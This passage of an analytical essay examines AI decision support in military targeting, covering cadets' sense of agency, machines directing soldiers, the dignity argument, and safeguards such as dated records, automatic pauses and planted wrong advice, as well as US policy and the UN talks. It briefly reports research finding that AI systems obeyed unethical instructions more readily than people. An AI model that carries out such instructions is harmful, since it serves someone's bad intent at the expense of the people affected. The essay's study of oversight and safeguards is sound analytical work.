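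Military life may weaken the sense of agency even without AI. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilians. Civilians perceived longer intervals between their actions and the outcomes when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The cadets perceived long intervals in both cases, which suggests that their sense of agency was weak even when they chose freely. The researchers attribute this to the military environment, partly because civilians who thought they would suit military life did not show the same pattern.

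*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is a later field study of moral advice from a familiar adviser. For three months, 62 American cadets worked with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. Then, in a fictional war, they chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians would result in about six million deaths in total, while saving all the soldiers would result in about four million.

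Each cadet made a choice and then received written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one.

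Every cadet in the study received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. They also all received the two recommendations in the same order. Still, the robot was about as persuasive as the person. Across a whole army, an AI adviser could have a larger effect than a human one, because every headquarters that used it would get the same bad moral argument.

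None of these experiments shows that the cadets became worse at moral judgment. Changing one's mind after hearing a good reason is part of judging well, and a person can feel fully responsible for a terrible decision. Research on civilians gives more direct evidence that delegation can worsen conduct. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, in which people acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. This supports the warning in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (Nalin and Tripodi, 2023) that people who feel free of responsibility may stop considering the ethics of a machine's decisions. But lying for gain is different from killing under orders, and soldiers might behave differently.

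### Distance and moral injury

Feeling less responsible may also protect people from moral injury, the lasting harm that can come from doing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. *A Taste of Armageddon*, which treats moral injury as a deterioration of character, considers whether armed forces must replace soldiers with autonomous weapons to spare them the burden of killing. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that a state owes it to its troops to deploy an autonomous weapon if the weapon follows the law of war as well as the average drone with a human operator, and if no other feasible method exposes them to as little moral, psychological and physical danger.

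*The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites an Air Force study in which 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 12% to 17% for veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan. The lower rate seems to support the idea that distance protects people, but drone operators also face far less physical danger, which could explain much of the difference. Post-traumatic stress is also different from moral injury, since a soldier who is ambushed can develop post-traumatic stress without having done anything she thinks wrong.

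Distance can make it easier to harm someone. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an authority figure told participants to punish another person with what they believed were electric shocks, and they obeyed less often when that person was physically closer. An operator who sees only a symbol on a map may feel less for the people it represents, which could help her sleep but also lead her to approve more strikes.

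Members of a human-machine team can also suffer moral injury over outcomes they had little control over. Suppose two officers approve similar strikes on buildings with equal care, and one of the buildings turns out to be a clinic. Philosophers call this moral luck, which *Conscientious Centaurs* discusses in the context of human-machine teams. The officer who approved the strike on the clinic may spend years asking what she missed. If the software didn't show her the evidence, she may never find an answer, while an officer who had gathered the evidence herself could go back over it.

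### When the machine directs the people

The cadets in these experiments could ignore the machine, but Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that many soldiers will in practice have to follow its instructions. They call a team that works this way a minotaur, after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine does the thinking and people do the physical work. In Scharre's centaur model, by contrast, a person directs the machines.

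Their main reason is that software has advanced faster than robots. A computer can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to pick out targets, but robots struggle to cross mud and rubble or load a gun. This makes it easier to replace the officer who chooses the target than the crew who carry the shells. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way. Software assigns goods to the places where workers can collect them fastest, so workers need directions from a handheld device to find a product.

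Sparrow and Henschke also expect the machine's advice to turn gradually into orders. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure in a window as a threat, using sensors she cannot see. If the headset is usually right, ignoring it endangers her and her squad. Other soldiers begin to blame anyone who hesitates, and eventually the army may punish hesitation. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's example of a centaur, is already a minotaur because its operators are unlikely to contradict it.

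They offer strong moral arguments in favour of minotaurs. A machine that knows where every friendly unit is could prevent soldiers from shooting each other, and faster targeting gives the enemy less time to fire. There is also a moral reason to win a just war, and they expect minotaurs to defeat centaurs. However, this prediction depends on robots remaining clumsy. If robots improve enough, armies may have less need for human bodies as well.

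One objection to machine command draws on Immanuel Kant's view that people must never treat others merely as means. A machine cannot respect a soldier's free will, so it seems able only to use her. Another objection draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary because a machine cannot give reasons or respond to them.

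Sparrow and Henschke think both objections have merit but note that they also apply to human command. Soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and generals sometimes sacrifice them without explaining why. Still, a human officer can listen to a corporal who knows that a street is mined, or refuse to pass on an order she thinks is wrong. Engineers could give a machine a way to receive objections, and a language model can give reasons for an order, but those reasons may not be what caused it.

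A soldier who enlists accepts that she may be ordered to risk her own life, but the person she is ordered to kill has not agreed to anything. She has a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, which she cannot recognize if she receives only coordinates. Gun crews who take coordinates from a human headquarters already have this problem. Machine command makes it worse if nobody at headquarters has examined the target either.

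### The dignity of the person killed

The dignity argument concerns the victim. According to this argument, killing someone is so grave that it can be justified only if a being who understands the value of a life has judged that there is sufficient reason to kill that person. A machine has no such understanding, so killing on its judgment treats a person as an object to sort, even if the target is lawful and the machine makes no mistake.

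Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that a computer only compares pixels with statistical patterns and does not see a child or a broom. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge". The related argument about dignity would apply even to a perfect classifier.

Much ordinary killing in war also fails this test. An artillery crew may know nothing about the people under its shells, and a terrified conscript who fires at a shadow has not considered the value of a life. Defenders of the argument can reply that someone in the chain of command usually considered whether to attack. But a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in a particular area has also made a more general judgment of this kind.

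The argument therefore applies to varying degrees, including to decision support. If an officer approves a name after a few seconds because the software recommended it, the victim has received little more human consideration than the victim of an autonomous weapon. Sparrow and Henschke make a similar link between two positions that people often hold separately, writing that if it is wrong for machines to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how it could be acceptable for machines to kill people.

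Dignity also matters to those who would die because of a human mistake. If humans would kill ten civilians in an operation and a machine would kill five, choosing humans for the operation out of respect for human life means accepting five more deaths.

### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin develops this reply. According to Vallor, he argues that machines could apply force without anger, vengeance, bias, fear or laziness, and could eventually make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. Soldiers sometimes shoot prisoners after losing a friend, or misread a scene after 20 hours without sleep.

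Fear can influence decisions to fire even when everyone behaves lawfully. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado fired because they thought they were under attack. Waiting would probably have exposed the mistake. An uncrewed battery could have taken the risk of waiting, because a real missile would have destroyed only equipment. A robot searching a house could similarly wait to see whether an unidentified person shoots first.

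If such a machine reduced civilian deaths, a commander with a legal duty to take precautions would need a very good reason not to use it. Rejecting it to give her officers practice in moral judgment would mean letting more civilians die. Vallor accepts that any moral assessment must take a reduction in civilian casualties into account, and she would allow automation where people consistently make intolerable errors.

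Arkin's case depends on whether engineers can build such a machine. Nalin and Tripodi describe two approaches to building ethics into software. Designers can write in principles, which will not adapt when circumstances change, or they can let the machine learn from people's behaviour, in which case it may also learn their mistakes. For example, a machine trained on the decisions of frightened soldiers could reproduce the effects of fear even though it feels none.

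The machine's obedience is also a danger. Soldiers sometimes refuse to commit a massacre, and a government that wants one may have to find others who will. Rahwan reports that AI systems followed unethical instructions more often than people did, and that the built-in safeguards were inadequate. The tasks in that research did not involve weapons, but the results show that a machine without anger or fear can still carry out someone else's bad intentions.

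### How to compare people and machines

Ramos's own story shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from single cases. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

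Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat and machines should only inform it. Yet in his story, human judgment failed even though the troops were experienced and several sources agreed. Arkin could cite this failure as evidence for his side. Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His readiness to take responsibility is admirable, but it did not make the decision more accurate.

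An F-15E officer over Kosovo steered his missile away from what looked like a church, and his decision supports the opposite conclusion. But people remember such cases because they are dramatic, and nobody knows how many churches other tired officers failed to notice or how many a good classifier would have spared.

A fair comparison would test people alone, machines alone and human-machine teams on the same large set of realistic cases, including deception, surrender and civilians behaving unexpectedly. Investigators would need an independent record of who was present in each case. They would report wrongful killings and failures to stop a real attack separately.

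To test for deskilling, an armed force could randomly assign new officers to train with or without decision support, follow them for several years, and then test both groups without it. The tests would have to cover moral judgment as well as speed and technical accuracy. For example, officers could receive a lawful recommendation that a decent commander would refuse, and explain how they would respond. Experienced assessors who did not know how each officer had trained could then score the officers' reasons.

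Suppose that experienced people make 10 wrongful strikes in every 100. With the software, a team makes 4. If jamming or an unfamiliar enemy makes the software useless, officers who have lost their skill make 25. If this happens in a share q of strikes, the average number of wrongful strikes per 100 is

4 × (1 − q) + 25 × q

This stays below 10 as long as q is less than about 29%. With these invented numbers, even severe deskilling would not cancel the benefit unless the software failed often. But the result assumes the number of strikes stays the same. If the software never failed but led the force to carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, the team would make 12 wrongful strikes, two more than the people would have made without the software.

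## Which safeguards stop errors from spreading

Human-machine teams will make some errors however accurate their members become. A safeguard can stop an error before the next person or machine relies on it, but each safeguard works only against particular failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it can stop | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and sources on data | An old record that looks current, or one sighting counted several times | A recent picture that somebody misread |
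| A second check with different data | A fault in one database or sensor | A decoy that fools both sources |
| Recording one's own judgment first | Copying the machine without noticing | Giving up a correct judgment afterwards |
| Displays of uncertainty | A guess that looks like a fact | A confident mistake |
| Limits on area, duration and number of engagements | One fault repeated many times | The first wrong strikes |
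| Automatic pauses | A sudden rise in errors or disagreement | An error on which everyone agrees |
| Training with wrong advice | Habitual agreement with the software | An error that the reviewer has no evidence to detect |

### Old records and shared sources

A date on a record is useful only if it shows when someone last observed the site. If a clerk fixes a spelling error in 2025 in an entry based on a 2012 picture, the edit date makes the evidence look 13 years newer than it is. Software should therefore copy the observation date and the original source into every summary and map that uses the record.

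An officer can use the date when someone last looked at a site to estimate roughly the risk that its use has changed. Suppose 1% of military sites change use each year. The chance that a site has changed is then 1% after one year and 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%, after nine. A headquarters could block any target whose evidence is too old until someone obtains a new picture. If 200 of 1,000 targets failed that test and each took ten minutes to recheck, the staff would need about 33 hours of work, plus satellites or drones that other units may want.

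The source matters as much as the date. In the earlier example of the fuel lorry, a source label on each report would have stopped the software from counting one sighting as five. Recording sources also helps investigators. War on the Rocks cites a review that reconstructed what analysts had seen and what they had assumed in a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021. Investigators cannot do this if nobody can trace how software nominated a target.

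The evidence for these labels comes from past accidents and arithmetic, not trials. Palantir's later checking tools for Maven have reportedly caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many they miss.

A second check needs different data, because a reviewer who consults the same stale register will usually repeat its mistake. A rule could require the second reviewer to use an image or database that the first did not, and to answer a different question, such as who lives or works near the building. The AI critic that War on the Rocks proposes would need the same independence. If it reads only the database behind the recommendation, it can find a legal or logical flaw but not a wrong address.

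Checking a target against different data can divert a drone from other surveillance, and a mobile launcher may leave before the drone arrives. A headquarters that cannot recheck every target can still recheck a random sample. If 1% of records are wrong and the staff compare 50 randomly chosen targets a day with new images, they have a 39% chance of finding at least one bad record on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. Sampling does not catch errors in the targets left unchecked, but it gives commanders an estimate of the error rate, which they might otherwise learn only after mistaken strikes have killed people.

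### What reviewers see, and when

Some designers ask a reviewer to record her own identification of each target before the software shows its answer. This stops her from adopting the software's answer without noticing, but she needs time to form her own opinion. At two minutes per target, reviewing 340 targets a day takes about 11 hours.

The evidence that recording a person's judgment before the machine answers improves the final decision is weak. Holbrook's participants answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. The record would be more useful if a disagreement automatically led to a new picture or another reviewer, so that the person who had just heard the machine's answer did not decide alone.

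*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. Recording each reviewer's first answer makes this possible. If a reviewer initially disagrees with the software in 12 of 100 cases but overrules it in only one, supervisors can examine the other 11. She may have been right to change her mind every time, so supervisors would need to find out what the objects were.

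Displays of uncertainty help operators distinguish a guess from a well-supported identification, which can otherwise look the same on a screen. Engineers can train several models for one task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They can also calibrate a model, which means adjusting its confidence scores until about 70 of every 100 identifications scored at 70% are correct. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, note that such methods often need a lot of computing power and specialist knowledge, and that many commercial systems don't include these methods.

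Even with these methods, a model can be confident and wrong. Stadelmann and his co-authors compare a trained model to a curve drawn through known points. Where the points are far apart, the curve still gives a value, even though no data supports it. Similarly, a model trained to recognise launchers in a desert may label a shape in a snowy forest without any sign that its training data included no such terrain.

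A confidence figure may also apply to only part of what the officer is judging. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right about 95% of image patches. If the errors are independent, an item that fills 30 patches has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one mistake. An officer who sees "95%" beside a large compound needs to know whether the figure refers to the whole compound or to one patch of the image. In either case, the figure doesn't account for errors in the register, so software can report 99% confidence that it has found the building listed as a barracks even when the listing is wrong.

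Simple displays can create errors. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that turns green above 50% and red below it, so a tiny change in the data can reverse the advice. Engineers can steady the light by requiring 55% to turn it green and 45% to turn it red again, but it will then sometimes react late to a real change.

### Limits and automatic pauses

Limits on area, duration and number of engagements reduce what Scharre calls damage potential. In his absence-of-contact case, the earlier drone with eight missiles could hit eight civilian radars, and 50 such drones could hit 400. If each drone had to stop after two engagements until someone renewed its permission, one drone could hit two radars and 50 could hit 100.

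If the limit itself works, it caps the harm from a bad label, a software error or an enemy trick, even when nobody predicted the fault. It does not make any single shot more accurate, and a drone that loses contact may return with six unfired missiles while real enemy radars keep working.

An automatic pause stops new engagements when a warning sign passes a threshold. Suppose reviewers with fresh images normally reject 10% of the software's nominations, and the headquarters pauses if they reject at least six in a batch of 20. Chance alone would trigger a pause in about 1% of batches. At 340 targets a day, or 17 batches, that means a needless pause roughly every five days. If a faulty update raised the rejection rate to 40%, the first batch would have an 87% chance of triggering a pause.

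The same rule would fail at a headquarters where the reviewers used the same outdated register as the software, because they would approve the bad targets and the rejection rate would not rise. Thresholds based on disagreement therefore depend on checks that use different data. A force could also set a threshold for the number of requests, which would have caught the case where 20 drones all requested a strike on the same lorry.

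Pauses have had mixed results in practice. The five-second halt in the flash crash covered only the futures market, and Patriot's standby setting did not prevent the loss of the Navy F-18. A pause needs a safe way to restart. An enemy could also exploit pauses by using decoys that provoke disagreement to switch off a defence. Pauses are better suited to planned attacks on buildings than to defending a ship against an approaching missile.

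### Practising on wrong advice

If software is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who examines 100 cases in an exercise will see about one mistake and learn mostly that the software is right. Instructors can instead plant 20 wrong recommendations and reveal them afterwards. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would then find about 16, and one who catches 40% would find about eight, a large enough difference to tell them apart. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

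Instructors also have to count how many correct recommendations the reviewer rejects, because someone who learns to expect a trick in every exercise may become too suspicious of good advice. Planting false targets in a live system would be dangerous, since failing to remove one could cause the error that the training is supposed to prevent.

The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but they do not come from a test of this method. Evidence from cars suggests that warnings alone may not be enough. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 because the controls on its driver-assistance feature might not prevent misuse. The company sent out an update with more prominent alerts and a rule that eventually suspended the feature for inattentive drivers, but the update required no training, and drivers could ignore the written explanation.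 In April 2024 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the feature and the update. Kahn and colleagues recommend requiring users to meet a standard of understanding before they operate such systems.

### Testing the whole team

A classifier and a human reviewer can each pass separate tests and still fail together. The classifier's test may not reveal that it relies on an old register, and the reviewer's test may use a perfect register. The fault appears only when both use the same bad record. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination, such as Patriot's automatic mode and the order to make the launchers ready.

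Larwood and colleagues propose looking for such failures while engineers are still designing the system. An analyst draws what the person and the machine each observe, conclude, decide and do, and marks every point where one passes something to the other. The analyst then asks how each exchange could go wrong, for example because the output changes too often or takes too long to understand, and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

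The paper's worked example is an imaginary airport where software advises a controller on the order in which aircraft should land. After an unexpected landing request, the software recommends a new order that the controller cannot understand in time. She may ignore the software from then on, or accept its advice without understanding it. The method traces the problem back to possible causes, which could include data at the edge of what the designers planned for, or a recommendation that changes with every small change in the input. It also considers how later steps can reduce or amplify the error. The method is a disciplined way to ask questions, but the paper applies it only to this invented case and reports no evidence that it finds more faults than engineers would find without it.

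The team also needs a realistic exercise, because analysis on paper cannot show what a tired crew will do. Testers would use the real crew, displays, databases and deadlines, and choose cases where the testers already know what each object is. They would plant one fault, such as an out-of-date label, and record how many later steps repeated it. They would then rerun the same cases, removing one safeguard at a time, to see which safeguards limited the spread of the error.

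To show with 95% confidence that a human-machine team makes wrongful strikes in fewer than 1% of cases, testers would need 299 cases in a row without one, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The result would apply only to the team they tested. Hegseth's rule that units receive new commercial models within 30 days of release could mean several new versions a year, and a new model may fail in different situations from the old one.

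Recent policy favours reusing earlier safety reviews and test results. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must use one another's test results. This avoids waste when nothing relevant has changed, but its safety for a human-machine team depends on whether officials count a less experienced crew or a different data feed as a material change.

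Existing methods of assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe enough to use, were not designed for this problem. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research outline from a consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, judges that methods such as MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, fall short for human-machine teams. Engineers have no method for turning a property they want the whole team to have into software requirements they can verify. If they want a team never to strike based on an outdated record, for example, they can prove that the screen displays the record's date, but not that the officer will read it and act on it. Larwood and colleagues add that nobody has a settled way to validate the limits within which an AI system works reliably.

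### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, already covers this kind of failure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its first version in 2012 listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended attacks, along with software errors and cyberattacks. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, explains the first major revision, from January 2023, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

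The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, as AP quotes it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It also wrote that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding what kind of target a weapon can attack, where and for how long, without approving each shot.

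A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Lawfare explains that the directive determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before the military develops them, and that it doesn't ban any type of weapon. An official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

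Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the review works. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon declined to comment on any particular system when asked which weapons had gone through the review.

The directive's definition largely excludes decision-support software because a person still formally chooses the target. Such software does not trigger the extra review, however quickly that person approves its recommendations, though the law of war and ordinary testing rules still apply. As a result, software that ranks 1,000 buildings for officers to approve in a day may not need the approval from senior officials that a weapon choosing among three radars may need.

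A defence bill in the Senate would narrow that gap. As NOTUS described it in June 2026, the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", extending the directive's phrase to decision support. But the bill does not define the phrase, so an approval that took a few seconds might satisfy it. The bill would also require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons.

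The update that Trump ordered in June was due in early September, and the White House text calls for a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. Vincent's report of 2 December on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command lists deadlines for guidance to the forces, robotics career fields and the choice of a commander, but no revised rules for weapons.

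Opinions differ on how much should change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wants the definitions updated and considers the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology. He was less concerned with the update than with a law that would secure the human role in decisions about force.

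Targeting doctrine has meanwhile gone further than the directive. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require complete autonomy. It also warns that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

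Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was more cautious in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He said that people still do most of the work of developing targets and insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level". Again, "appropriate" does not specify how much checking that involves.

### Meaningful human control and the talks in Geneva

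Many governments and campaigners prefer the standard of meaningful human control, under which a person must have the information, time and authority to make a real decision about using force. Drawing on earlier philosophical work, Stadelmann and colleagues write that the whole system must respond to human reasons and let others establish who was responsible, and that a person's presence or formal veto is not enough.

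This standard fits decision support better than the directive does. Under it, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike and cannot see the images lacks control. But the standard does not say how much time or information is enough. A military could make it more exact by planting wrong strikes in realistic exercises and measuring what share of them officers stop. If they stop only 30%, their control is poor, whatever their formal authority. Governments would still have to agree on an acceptable percentage.

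The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict other uses to military objectives, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Its 2021 position also calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and for limits on the duration, area and scale of use. Those legal limits correspond to the technical ones described above. They are easier to verify than an officer's state of mind, although an inspector might struggle to confirm a setting that a software update can change.

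| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Human role | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy, with a waiver | "Appropriate levels" of judgment | Largely outside |
| Meaningful human control | Proposed standard | Enough information, time and authority | Could be covered |
| Red Cross position | Proposal for a treaty | Limits on targets, area, duration and scale | Outside |
| UN talks | No new agreement | Still under discussion | Outside their main subject |

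The UN talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, but not on whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the convention acts only if every member agrees.

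The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue work for two more years. According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a newsletter that compiles press reports, the chair had proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol, while Washington had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding one. The final text keeps the two years but asks countries to "elaborate" an instrument, because some rejected the word "negotiate".

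Existing law already applies to weapons that choose targets themselves, and a treaty could limit them. But the treaty talks concern weapons that act without human approval, so even the strictest proposal might not have changed how Central Command checked the school in Minab.

### How the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

People also have to apply the rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, summarises an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO reviewed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included software that identifies targets and supports tactical decisions. The GAO asked one official from each how the project followed six tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets call for verification and real-time monitoring,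 among other things.

Most had taken at least initial steps. But four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Without monitoring, a force has no good way to notice that a classifier has become less accurate or that reviewers have stopped rejecting anything.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects, but a team that has looked for risks may be safer than one that has found none. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to describe all 300. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

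The division that manages education on the guidelines could hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm teams before the war with Iran show how easily leaders can remove a check that nobody is required to carry out. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties of the office that oversees AI and resolve the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

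### Whether safeguards cost too much speed

The usual objection to safeguards is that an enemy without them will decide faster and win. Hegseth uses a version of this argument in his counter-drone memo, which has commanders weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. That is reasonable when an armed drone is approaching a base. But the memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, which gives an official who has doubts a reason to approve.

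The reply is that speed is no advantage if it is unreliable. Suppose a force without checks carries out 100 strikes a day and 70 hit real military targets. With checks, 95% of its strikes hit such targets. If it can still carry out 80 strikes a day, it hits 76 targets, with four wrong strikes instead of 30. If the checks reduce it to 60 strikes, it hits only 57. With these invented rates, the force with checks hits more military targets only if it can still carry out at least 74 strikes a day.

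So even on military grounds alone, the reply is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and a force can find out which only by measuring its errors. Counting targets also leaves out the harm from wrong strikes, which use up scarce missiles, kill civilians and may hit friendly aircraft, as two of Patriot's 11 engagements did in 2003. War on the Rocks adds the loss of allies and public support. Even an enemy that cares about none of this may waste its weapons on decoys and empty buildings.

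The objection is strongest for checks that happen while a missile is in the air. War on the Rocks concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Many other safeguards happen earlier. A force can date its records, test its crews, practise with wrong advice and set limits on its weapons before the fighting starts, and it can take new pictures of fixed sites while other strikes go ahead. An air-defence crew with 60 seconds to decide has no time for any of this, so its safety depends mostly on what the force did beforehand.
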